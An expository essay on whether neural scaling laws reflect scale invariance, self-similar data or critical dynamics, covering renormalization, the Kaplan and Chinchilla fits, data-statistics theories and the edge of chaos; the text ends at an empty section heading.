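# Scale invariance and self-similarity in neural scaling laws

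## What does it mean to have no characteristic scale, and do neural scaling laws qualify?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts. A language model is trained on text split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and its task is to predict the next token. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Test loss is the same quantity measured on text not used in training. It falls as the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D or the training compute C (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) increases, and on logarithmic axes its plot against any of these is close to a straight line. These regularities are called neural scaling laws.

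A straight line of slope −a on log-log axes is a power law, y = c·x^(−a), with exponent a and coefficient c. Physicists know power laws from systems at a critical point, such as a magnet at the temperature where its magnetism vanishes. At that point, fluctuations of every size occur and no size is typical. This resemblance has led physicists to try their tools on neural networks, and in the process people often conflate three claims: that the loss curve is scale-free, that the training data are self-similar, and that the network is a critical system. The claims are independent, so a loss curve can be scale-free even if the data are not self-similar and the network is not near a critical point.

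### Scale invariance and power laws

A relation f is scale-invariant if stretching its input by any factor λ does nothing except multiply its output by some factor g(λ):

f(λx) = g(λ)·f(x)

Only power laws behave like this. Mark Newman's 2005 review *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives a proof that takes a few lines. Set x = 1, which shows that g(λ) = f(λ)/f(1). Put that back in, so that f(λx) = f(λ)f(x)/f(1). Now differentiate both sides with respect to λ and set λ = 1:

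x·f′(x) = −a·f(x), where −a = f′(1)/f(1)

If f is smooth and the condition holds for every λ, the only solution of this equation is f(x) = f(1)·x^(−a).

An exponential, f(x) = e^(−x/ℓ), fails the condition because it has a characteristic scale, a built-in length ℓ at which its behaviour changes. Doubling x from ℓ to 2ℓ divides f by about 2.7, while doubling it from 10ℓ to 20ℓ divides f by about 22,000, so the size of the drop is enough to work out where on the curve the doubling started. On a power law with a = 1, every doubling of x halves the value, so the drop is the same wherever the doubling starts.

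Self-similarity is a related idea, but it describes objects and processes, while scale invariance describes relations between numbers. An object is self-similar if its parts, once enlarged, look like the whole. The Sierpinski triangle is made by removing the middle quarter of a triangle, then the middle quarter of each of the three triangles that remain, and so on forever. A version with sides twice as long contains three copies of the original, so the amount of material triples each time the side length L doubles, which means it grows as L^1.585. Coastlines are self-similar only in their statistics. No bay is an exact copy of a larger one, but a map of a short stretch is about as ragged as a map of a long one. Measuring either kind of object gives a power law, but a power law does not imply that the thing measured is self-similar.

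### Magnets, critical points and the renormalization group

The Ising model is physicists' standard toy model of a magnet. It is a lattice of spins that each point up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbouring spins tend to agree. The model's behaviour depends on a single number J, the strength of that tendency relative to the temperature. If J is small, heat scrambles the spins, and knowing one spin helps to predict only those close by. The correlation length is the distance over which this predictive power dies away. If J is large, most spins line up and the lattice is magnetic. In two dimensions, the model passes continuously from one phase to the other at a critical point, J ≈ 0.44, where the correlation length becomes infinite.

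Newman uses percolation, an even simpler model, to explain why an infinite correlation length produces power laws. One colours each square of a large grid with probability p and looks at the connected clusters of coloured squares. Away from the critical value, p ≈ 0.593, the clusters have a typical size, and the distribution of cluster areas depends on how a given area compares with that size. At the critical value, the typical size diverges. The only remaining unit of area is a single grid square, and redrawing the grid with coarser squares leaves the large clusters roughly unchanged. The distribution must therefore satisfy the scale-invariance condition, at least for large clusters, so it must be a power law.

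The renormalization group (RG) turns this redrawing into a repeated calculation. Each step averages out the finest detail, rescales what remains so that it looks like the original lattice, and computes the new coupling. A fixed point is a description that a step leaves unchanged. If each step doubles the lattice spacing, it halves the correlation length measured in spacings. The correlation length at a fixed point must therefore equal half of itself, so it is either zero, which means the spins are independent, or infinite, which means the system is scale-free.

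The one-dimensional chain of spins makes this concrete. It is a textbook case that Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, use to introduce the method. Each pair of neighbours s₁ and s₂ contributes a factor e^(J·s₁s₂) to the probability of a configuration. Since s₁s₂ is always +1 or −1, that factor equals cosh J · (1 + s₁s₂ tanh J). To remove the middle spin of three, multiply the factors of its two links and add up the cases s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1. The terms with a single s₂ cancel, leaving something proportional to 1 + s₁s₃ tanh² J, which is exactly the factor for a direct link between s₁ and s₃. The new coupling J′ therefore obeys

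tanh J′ = tanh² J

If J starts at 1, repeatedly removing every second spin reduces it to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11, approaching the fixed point J = 0. The correlation length, which for the chain is −1/ln(tanh J), starts at 3.7 spacings and halves each time. Unless J is infinite (zero temperature), the chain looks like a row of unrelated spins from far enough away. So the chain has no critical point at any positive temperature, and its correlations decay exponentially with distance. In two dimensions, however, a third fixed point lies between J = 0 and J = ∞, and a lattice tuned to J ≈ 0.44 flows towards it.

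Many systems flow to the same fixed point. Their small-scale details stop mattering, and at large distances they share the same exponents, even if one is a magnet and another a boiling fluid. Physicists call this universality. It is much of the appeal of the analogy with neural networks, because if it applied to them, the exponents of scaling laws would not depend on a model's details.

### What the scaling laws measure

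Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They left out of N the parameters of the lookup tables that turn tokens into vectors, because the trend came out cleaner that way. When only one resource limited performance, they found

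L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c/C)^0.050

where the law for compute assumes the best choice of model size for each budget. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. A single formula covers N and D together:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

The constant N_c, about 8.8 × 10^13 parameters, is the model size at which the loss would equal 1. It is not a characteristic scale, because its value depends on the units of loss. Measuring loss in bits instead of natural-log units would raise N_c by a factor of about 120. Kaplan and colleagues note that such constants have no fundamental meaning, since they also change with the choice of vocabulary.

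None of these formulas has a floor, so they all imply that the loss approaches zero as the model and dataset grow. The real loss can't do that, because even a perfect model couldn't fully predict text. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the curves must eventually flatten, though they saw no sign of this in the range they tested.

The next formula put the floor in. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

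L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They read E as the entropy of natural text, the loss of an ideal predictor. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for having taken a limited number of training steps on a limited sample. The formula took the name of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the same team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test its conclusions. E is the irreducible loss; whatever lies above it is the reducible loss.

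With unlimited data the third term vanishes, and one can check directly which part of the loss is scale-free.

| Parameters N | Reducible loss, A/N^α | Total loss, E + A/N^α |
|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 0.354 | 2.044 |
| 10^10 | 0.162 | 1.852 |
| 10^11 | 0.074 | 1.764 |

Each tenfold increase in parameters divides the reducible loss by 2.19. The total loss falls by a factor of 1.10 from 10^9 to 10^10 parameters and by 1.05 from 10^10 to 10^11. Because this factor changes with model size, the total loss is not scale-invariant. Its characteristic scale is the model size at which the reducible loss equals the irreducible loss. With these constants, that is about 10^7 parameters, somewhat below the smallest model in the fit. On log-log axes, the total loss falls with an average slope of 0.14 between 10^7 and 10^8 parameters, 0.08 between 10^8 and 10^9, and 0.02 between 10^10 and 10^11.

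A straight line would still appear to fit a short stretch of that bending curve well, but its slope would be far below the true exponent of 0.34. This probably partly explains why Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 is so much smaller, although the two teams also counted parameters differently and used different data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found in their experiments that leaving out the floor can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two.

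### Parameters and data together

Real training runs have finite data, so the test has to cover both variables. Write R for the reducible loss, A/N^α + B/D^β. Multiply N by λ^(1/α) and D by λ^(1/β). Each term shrinks by exactly λ, and therefore

R(λ^(1/α)·N, λ^(1/β)·D) = R(N, D)/λ

In the 1960s Benjamin Widom proposed this form, a generalized homogeneous function, for magnets and fluids near their critical points. His variables were the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of an applied field, each rescaled by its own power of a common factor. In neural scaling laws the corresponding variables are 1/N and 1/D, and the "critical point" would be an infinite model with infinite data. With the 2022 constants, halving the reducible loss takes 7.7 times the parameters and 11.9 times the tokens, whatever the starting point.

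Holding D fixed breaks the symmetry. At Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term is fixed at 0.163, and the parameter term falls to the same value at N ≈ 10^10. Well below that size, adding parameters reduces the reducible loss at nearly the full power-law rate. Above it, the returns diminish sharply. Successive tenfold increases from 10^9 parameters divide the reducible loss by 1.59, 1.37 and 1.20. The dataset size therefore sets a characteristic model size, which grows in proportion to D^(β/α), or roughly D^0.82. A magnet slightly off its critical temperature behaves similarly, appearing scale-free at short distances but not beyond its correlation length.

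Kaplan and colleagues found that their measure of overfitting, the extra loss from having too little data, depended on N and D almost entirely through the ratio N^0.74/D, so curves for different dataset sizes fell on top of one another. The smallest dataset, about 20 million tokens, was the exception. The best use of compute requires scaling N and D so that the two terms of the Hoffmann formula stay in a constant ratio. The reducible loss is then again a pure power law, now in compute C, with exponent αβ/(α + β), about 0.15.

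Any sum of two power laws has this symmetry, so the match with Widom follows simply from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues chose to fit. Barkeshli and colleagues found that this formula often fits markedly worse than alternatives. They prefer to fit one variable at a time and let the floor and the exponent depend on the variable held fixed. If the exponents do vary in this way, the homogeneity is only approximate. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed a slight curvature in how the best achievable loss falls with compute, with small and large models implying different slopes.

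### The 2024 replication

The constants above are historical. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original data points by reading positions and colours out of a published figure, set aside five outliers, and fitted the same formula again. They obtained

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The new fit has a data exponent of 0.37, compared with 0.28 in the original paper, and its floor is higher by about 0.12. Two errors explain the difference. The original paper rounded its constants too coarsely. Its unrounded data exponent was 0.2849, and rounding this to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 10^11 tokens. More seriously, the original fitting routine stopped before it had converged because it averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them. Hoffmann's team confirmed this. The old fit also implied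 that the best ratio was about 70 training tokens per parameter, although the team used 20 for Chinchilla. The new fit gives about 20.

The scale-invariance results still hold with the refitted constants. With unlimited data, the reducible loss at 10^9, 10^10 and 10^11 parameters is 0.357, 0.160 and 0.072, so each tenfold increase in parameters divides it by about 2.23. These figures are close to the old ones, but everything that involves data changes a good deal. The characteristic model size at 1.4 trillion tokens rises from about 10^10 to about 9 × 10^10 parameters. Halving the reducible loss now takes 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens, or about 49 times the compute, compared with 91 times under the 2022 constants. The symmetry depends only on the form of the law, so it holds even when refitting changes practical quantities by factors of two or nine. Even the refitted B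 has a standard error of more than half its value. Liu and Gore (2026) note in *Neural Scaling Universality* that 0.28 and 0.37 are both near 1/3, the exponent they predict for language models in general.

### Why a good fit does not establish criticality

The first difficulty is statistical, because a straight line on log-log axes is necessary for a power law but not sufficient. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew samples of 100 numbers from a power law, a log-normal distribution and an exponential. All three looked roughly straight on log-log axes, and with so few points a formal test could not reject the power law for any of them. Their tests apply to probability distributions, which loss curves are not, but the warning about short ranges still applies. The models of Hoffmann and colleagues span a factor of about 230 in size, over which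 the parameter term shrinks by a factor of only about six. The loss floor has to be estimated in the same fit, and the 2024 correction changed the floor by an amount equal to most of the parameter term at 10^10 parameters.

Some alternatives to a power law still fit poorly. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponentials, each with its own loss floor, and found that the power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller for loss against data. For loss against parameters, it was 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception. This is good evidence against an exponential, but weaker evidence against subtler departures from a power law, such as an exponent that slowly drifts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and the predicted models widens.

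Even an exact power law would not show that a system is critical, because many other processes produce power laws. Newman's review describes several. If someone types at random on a keyboard, the number of possible words grows exponentially with length while the frequency of each one falls exponentially, and the two exponentials combine into a power law for word frequencies. A random walk returns to its starting point for the first time after t steps with a probability that falls as t^(−3/2). Cities or web pages that gain new members in proportion to those they already have end up with power-law sizes. None of these processes is at a phase transition. Newman adds that criticality is an awkward explanation for power laws in nature, since most systems reach a critical point only if they are tuned very precisely. The known exception is self-organized criticality, in which a system's own dynamics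 bring it to the critical point. In one model of forest fires, for example, trees grow until they form a connected forest, and lightning then burns it back.

In 2012, Stumpf and Porter argued in *Critical Truths About Power Laws* that most reported power laws lack statistical support. Shared exponents did reveal shared dynamics in the study of phase transitions, but Physics World reported at the time that the pair thought the record in other fields was not very promising.

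Neuroscientists have already had this argument. The sizes of activity bursts in brain tissue follow power laws, and many researchers concluded that the brain operates near a critical point. Some then looked for stronger evidence in the relations between exponents, such as those for the size and duration of bursts. In an opinion paper, *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*, Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026) object that these relations hold in any scale-invariant system. Criticality implies scale invariance, but scale invariance does not imply criticality. They favour a different mechanism, in which neurons draw on slowly recovering resources, and point to simulations where power laws persist over a more than threefold range of recovery times. To distinguish the two explanations, they propose changing a parameter. Power laws should quickly give way to exponentials near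 a critical point, but persist in a broad scale-free phase.

Existing data allow a crude version of that test for scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues varied the shape of their networks at a fixed number of parameters, and found that changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of one with 48 narrower layers. This counts against the idea that the power law in the loss depends on fine tuning, at least of shape, but the network could still be critical in some other respect, or training could drive it to a critical point. A loss curve doesn't measure a correlation length, so evidence for one would have to come from inside the network.

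## Does the power law in loss come from self-similar data?

If the power law in the loss does not depend on a finely tuned network, it might come from the training data. Many theorists hold some version of this view, arguing that text and images already contain power laws, which carry over to the network's loss curve.

### How a loss curve can inherit a power law

Break up what a model has to learn into independent patterns, called modes, and list their strengths from strongest to weakest. This list is the spectrum. Suppose that mode k adds k^(−1−a) to the loss until the model learns it, and that the model learns the strongest n modes perfectly and none of the others. The loss left over is the sum of all the later contributions, which for large n is close to an integral:

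Σ k^(−1−a) over k > n ≈ ∫ k^(−1−a) dk from n to ∞ = n^(−a)/a

With a = 1, the remaining loss is 0.095 after 10 modes, 0.00995 after 100 and 0.0010 after 1,000. If each mode were instead half as strong as the one before it, the loss would decay exponentially, halving with every mode learned. In this picture, the loss is scale-free only because the spectrum is scale-free. To get a neural scaling law from this result, we must also assume that n grows in proportion to the number of parameters or training examples.

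Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out a case where this assumption can be derived. They began by measuring the spectra of a set of small photographs and of Wikipedia text converted into vectors. Both were close to power laws from about the tenth mode onwards. They then solved a simplified learner, a linear regression on N random features of the data, trained on D examples. D examples can reveal at most D modes, and N features can represent at most N, so the power law available to the learner stops at whichever number is smaller. With the right penalty against overfitting, the loss is roughly proportional to

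(1/N + 1/D)^a

This explains the flattening. With a = 1 and D fixed at 1,000, raising N from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers this expression from 0.0020 to 0.0011, but raising N to 100,000 lowers it only to 0.00101, because the extra features have no further modes to represent.

The data's own power law may also end at some number of modes M. In this model, once N and D both exceed M, the loss drops to zero or, if the training labels contain random errors, falls as 1/D regardless of a. M would be a characteristic scale of the data, but Maloney and colleagues saw no sign of it in the language-model results of the time.

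The learner in the solvable model has fixed features, while a language model learns its own, so the match with real scaling laws is suggestive at best. A dataset can also have a power-law spectrum without being self-similar. In the solvable model, a data point is essentially a list of independent random numbers whose typical sizes decrease as a power law. That decrease produces the power law in the loss, even though the data point has no parts that could resemble the whole.

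### Geometry as the source

*Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022) proposes an explanation that doesn't require a power-law spectrum. It assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface (a manifold) of dimension d, and that a network uses its N parameters to divide this surface into about N cells, each with a width of about N^(−1/d). If the network fits a straight-line approximation inside each cell, its error grows as the square of the width, so the squared error falls as N^(−4/d). This argument requires only smoothness, because the power law comes from the relation between a cell's volume and its width.

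The theory is hard to test for language models. Sharma and Kaplan could give only a lower bound on the dimension of the data in GPT-type models, and the dimension the theory predicts depends heavily on which published exponent one uses. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies d ≈ 53, whereas the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted implies d ≈ 12.

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, uses percolation, the model of randomly coloured squares, to combine the two pictures. The grid represents the space of possible inputs, and neighbouring inputs belong to the same cluster if the same rule handles both. At the percolation threshold, in six or more dimensions, the size of the k-th largest cluster falls as k^(−2), which is the spectrum above with a = 1. Above the threshold, a single cluster dominates, and the loss should follow the manifold account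 instead. The critical point is therefore a property of the data, and the network need not be critical. Like other appeals to criticality, this explanation requires tuning, because natural data would have to be near the threshold. So far Brill has tested the idea only on toy data generated by percolation, and has left open how to convert the theory's "degrees of freedom" into parameters.

### Is language self-similar?

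There is some direct evidence that text is self-similar. In *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction*, Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani (2024) used Google's PaLM 2 to compute the surprise, −log p, of every token in a large collection of documents. They standardized these values to mean zero and variance one, then summed them along each text. The running total rises through passages that are hard to predict and falls through easy ones.

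Such a total is self-similar if its changes over τ times as many tokens have the same statistics as the original changes multiplied by τ^S. To find S, they measured how often the total barely changes over τ tokens, a probability that should fall as τ^(−S). The median S across types of text was 0.59 ± 0.08.

Self-similarity alone does not make data predictable. An ordinary random walk is self-similar, with S = 0.5, but its next step is completely unpredictable. So they also estimated the Hurst parameter H, which the hydrologist H. E. Hurst introduced in 1951 while studying the Nile. To estimate H, one takes a stretch of n tokens, subtracts the average drift, finds the distance between the highest and lowest points of the running total, and divides it by the standard deviation of the individual steps. The result grows as n^H. Independent steps give H = 0.5, while a larger value means that surprising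 passages tend to cluster, even over long distances. The median was 0.70 ± 0.09. Computer code had the highest value, 0.79. A collection of mathematics questions had 0.50, which makes sense because each document is a list of unrelated questions.

A third measurement in the same paper fits less well. If dependence were as strong as H suggests, the standard deviation of the change over τ tokens should grow as τ^0.70. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found an exponent of 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected for independent steps. They also used only the first 2,000 or so tokens of each document, about eight pages, so the power laws might not hold over the length of a chapter or a book. Training models on longer contexts, which they expected to capture more of this structure, did not improve performance on standard benchmarks when they compared contexts of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

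### From correlations in text to a loss exponent

None of this gives an exponent for the loss. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives one from two other statistics of text.

The first is how strongly tokens n places apart depend on each other. For every pair of tokens, one counts how often the second appears n places after the first and subtracts what chance would produce. The strongest pattern in the resulting table (its largest singular value) fades with distance as n^(−β). A training set of D tokens gives only an estimate of this table, with sampling noise of about 1/√D. Correlations weaker than the noise are useless to the model, so its usable context ends at a distance n* where n*^(−β) equals D^(−1/2). This gives

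n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

The second statistic is how much context helps. Let h(n) be the average uncertainty about the next token for an ideal predictor that sees the previous n tokens. It approaches its limit as h(n) − h(∞) ∝ n^(−γ). A model that makes good use of its n* tokens has a loss of about h(n*), and substituting for n* gives

L(D) − h(∞) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

More data therefore lowers the loss mainly by letting the model use tokens further back in the text. This works only if the model learns to use the context within its range faster than that range grows. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the remaining error fell faster than the theory requires. They expect shallow networks not to meet this condition.

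They measured both statistics on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Corpus | γ | β | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times the data should lengthen the usable context 3.7-fold and cut the reducible loss by about a third. For transformers trained from scratch, the slopes of the learning curves matched the predictions within error, except where the dataset was so large that the maximum context length became a constraint.

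A second, more demanding test compares separate learning curves for predictions made from exactly n tokens of context. These curves look quite different from one another, but they fall on top of one another when each loss is multiplied by n^γ and each dataset size is divided by n^(2β). Physicists use the same kind of collapse to analyse critical points, but here both exponents were fixed beforehand. Moving β or γ outside a narrow range generally made the collapse worse. The exception was a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves lined up better with a β of 0.6 to 0.7.

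This is the best evidence so far that a loss exponent can come from the statistics of text, though it has weaknesses. No one can count the frequencies of all long contexts, so the team estimated γ from the losses of trained models. The theory therefore uses one measurement on networks to predict another, although very different kinds of model gave consistent values. The main tests also use the raw loss without subtracting a floor. Leaving out the floor can halve a fitted exponent, so 0.185 and 0.141 are not directly comparable with the 0.28 and 0.37 from the two Chinchilla fits.

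The experiments also cover a short range, since even the largest training sets gave a usable context of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. WikiText's correlations follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and a different one beyond it, and the β in the table describes only the shorter distances. So WikiText has a characteristic scale, at about the length of a long sentence. If more data pushed the usable context past that length, the theory would predict a new slope in the loss, unless γ changed to compensate. Current models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more, and these experiments don't show whether the mechanism still dominates there.

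### Power-law loss without power-law data

One way to test the inheritance view is to train on data without power laws and check whether the loss still follows one. Barkeshli and colleagues did this with a graph of 8,192 nodes and about 50,000 links, where every possible link was equally likely. Each node had around 13 neighbours. They generated walks that moved to a randomly chosen neighbour at each step, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next node. Neither the graph nor the walks contain any power law, and correlations along a walk decay exponentially.

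The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 in parameters and 0.75 in data.

The result for data is the less surprising of the two. Predicting the walk requires learning a table of probabilities, which can be estimated by counting. An estimate from D observations is off by about 1/√D. The loss is lowest at the true probabilities and rises with the square of the error, so the excess loss from counting falls as 1/D. This power law holds for any finite table, whether or not it is self-similar. The transformer improved more slowly than counting would, with an exponent of 0.75 rather than 1.

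Counting gives no comparable baseline for how loss scales with parameters. A large enough network could store the whole table, and it is not obvious why the excess loss of smaller networks should follow a power law in their size. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that larger networks might be easier to optimize, since they reach a given loss in fewer steps. They also suggest that power laws might develop in the network's internal activity during training, in which case part of the inheritance view would still hold. They have not tested either idea.

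So power laws in the data are not necessary for power laws in the loss, but the data still affect the exponents. On a smaller graph of 1,000 nodes, the exponents were 0.67 in parameters and 0.68 in data. The team also trained the same kind of two-layer transformer on increasingly realistic text. With text generated from the frequencies of adjacent token pairs, the exponent in parameters was 0.98. It fell to 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, and to 0.50 for both text generated by a two-layer transformer and real text. The exponent in data varied much less, staying between 0.41 and 0.55. Putting a power law into the graph's connections made little difference and gave a slightly worse fit in parameters.

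### Exponents set by the network

Liu and Gore go further and argue that the exponents of today's language models do not depend on the details of the data. They attribute the exponents to three mechanisms.

The first is the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. When the target distribution is peaked, with most of the probability on a few tokens, the softmax becomes strongly nonlinear and the gradients shrink as a power law. The loss then falls as τ^(−1/3), where τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps.

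The second is superposition. A network of width m represents far more than m features, so their directions have to overlap. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and this interference adds a loss proportional to 1/m.

The third concerns depth. If the ℓ layers of a network make similar small corrections with independent errors, averaging over them leaves an error proportional to 1/ℓ. Layers that instead traced out one smooth transformation in finer and finer steps would give ℓ^(−3), but Liu and Gore think the evidence favours averaging. Together,

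L = L₀ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

The familiar scaling laws follow from this. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. At the best shape, m and ℓ grow in proportion, so each grows as N^(1/3) and the reducible loss from model size falls as N^(−1/3). If a model sees each token once, training time is roughly proportional to D, so the reducible loss from training time falls as D^(−1/3). With the best use of compute, N and D both grow as C^(1/2), so the total reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). Ten times the compute would divide this loss by about 1.5. The exponents are the same for all data and architectures, which affect only the coefficients.

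Liu and Gore compared the formula with Pythia (a public suite of eight language models), the reconstructed Chinchilla data and a separate model family called Farseer. Their main fits fix the exponents at the predicted values. The fits in the appendices are more informative because they let the exponents vary.

| Models | Variable | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (four models) | Training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
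| Chinchilla | Tokens | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | Tokens | 0.33 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Farseer | Parameters | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The exponents for time and tokens agree well with their predictions. The width exponent is about two standard errors from its prediction and Farseer's parameter exponent about three, which Liu and Gore call broadly consistent. They acknowledge that Pythia covers too narrow a range of sizes to settle the width and depth laws, and that the two can't be separated in Farseer because its models all have the same proportions. They also excluded 10 of the 245 Chinchilla points and 80 of the 404 Farseer points as undertrained, choosing the cutoffs that gave the smallest uncertainties in the fitted coefficients. Excluding points this way is defensible for a law that should hold only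 late in training, but it also makes the law harder to refute. Liu and Gore present universality as a hypothesis that needs more verification.

The graph experiments support half of Liu and Gore's case, since a power law in loss appeared without one in the data. The results fit less well with the other half, a fixed exponent in width, because networks of the same design had parameter exponents from 0.50 to 1.03 depending on what they learned. Liu and Gore could reply that the softmax argument does not apply to a walker with 13 equally likely next steps, because that distribution is not peaked, and that two-layer networks are very different from the large, well-trained models their formula describes.

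### How to tell the two views apart

Liu and Gore suggest that each kind of theory is right at a different stage of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, the softmax is only weakly nonlinear, and the exponent depends on the data, as in the 0.14 to 0.19 of Cagnetta and colleagues. Later, the predictions sharpen and the exponent settles at 1/3. This is plausible, but part of the gap between the exponents may come from the missing floor, and part from what the two teams varied. Cagnetta and colleagues limited the data while leaving plenty of compute, whereas tokens and training steps increase together in the Chinchilla-style runs.

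A cleaner test would train one architecture on several corpora with very different values of γ/(2β). TinyStories and WikiText are unsuitable because their predicted exponents differ by less than twice the combined error. Artificial languages would be better, since researchers can adjust γ and β separately. Suppose the predicted exponents were 0.15 for one corpus and 0.5 for another. Researchers would train on each until the model's predictions were sharply peaked, and fit the loss floor for both. Under the inheritance view, the two slopes should persist, whereas Liu and Gore expect both to end near 1/3 and differ only in their coefficients. If the inheritance view holds early in training and Liu and Gore's account holds later, each curve should bend from its own slope towards 1/3 as the model's predictions sharpen.

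Training on repeated data would also distinguish the theories. Repeating tokens does not reduce the sampling noise in their correlations, so on the first account the usable context stops growing and the loss levels off. Liu and Gore hold that the number of steps limits training, provided the data are varied enough, so on their account the loss should keep falling for some time as the model trains on the same text again.

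## Are deep networks critical systems, and does learning act like renormalization?

Physicists found that untrained deep networks with random weights have a critical point, where the correlation length becomes infinite.

### The edge of chaos

Each layer of a simple network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and passes every result through a nonlinear function such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Before training, the weights and biases are random numbers. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out what happens to two slightly different inputs as they pass through many such layers. If the layers are very wide, the signals soon settle to a steady size, often within four layers. From then on, each layer multiplies the small squared difference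 between them by the same factor:

χ = σ_w² × (average of φ′(z)²)

Here σ_w² sets the variance of the weights, φ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function, and the average is over the inputs z that the neurons in a layer receive. Larger weights raise χ by stretching every difference, but they also push more neurons onto the flat ends of tanh, where the slope is close to zero.

If χ is below 1, the network is in an ordered phase, where the representations of different inputs converge until they are indistinguishable at the last layer. If χ is above 1, the network is chaotic, and the representations of even similar inputs diverge until they have little in common. The edge of chaos is the line χ = 1 between the two phases.

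In the ordered phase, the squared difference after ℓ layers is proportional to χ^ℓ, which is the same as e^(−ℓ/ξ) with

ξ = −1/ln χ

This ξ is a correlation length measured in layers. It is 9.5 layers at χ = 0.9, 99.5 at χ = 0.99, and infinite at χ = 1. The formula is the same as for the chain of spins, with χ in place of tanh J. Unlike the chain, a network can reach its critical point with ordinary settings.

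At χ = 1, a correction that was negligible elsewhere takes over. Let ε be one minus the correlation between the two signals. Each layer now reduces ε by about cε², where c depends on the curvature of the nonlinear function, and after ℓ layers

ε_ℓ ≈ ε₀/(1 + cε₀ℓ)

With c = 0.1 and ε₀ = 0.5, ε falls to 0.083 after 100 layers and 0.0098 after 1,000. This tenfold increase in depth divides ε by about 8.5, and at greater depths the factor approaches ten. At χ = 0.9, ε would fall to about 0.00001 in the first 100 layers. The decay is now a power law instead of an exponential, so it has no characteristic depth and meets physicists' definition of a critical point.

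Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that it matters for training. Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Gradients pass backwards through the same layers, and each layer multiplies their squared size by the same χ, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. The team trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ, where the signal has shrunk by a factor of e^6, or about 400. They could not explain why the multiple was six, but the limit did not obviously depend on the dataset, the length of training or the optimization method.

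The critical point also disappears with any amount of dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting that switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. Two copies of the same input then pass through different neurons and come out slightly different, whatever the weights. Perfect correlation is therefore no longer a fixed point, and ξ stays finite everywhere. Schoenholz and colleagues found that switching off as few as 1 per cent of the neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. Shallower networks still trained, so learning does not require a critical point.

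### Real networks have finite width

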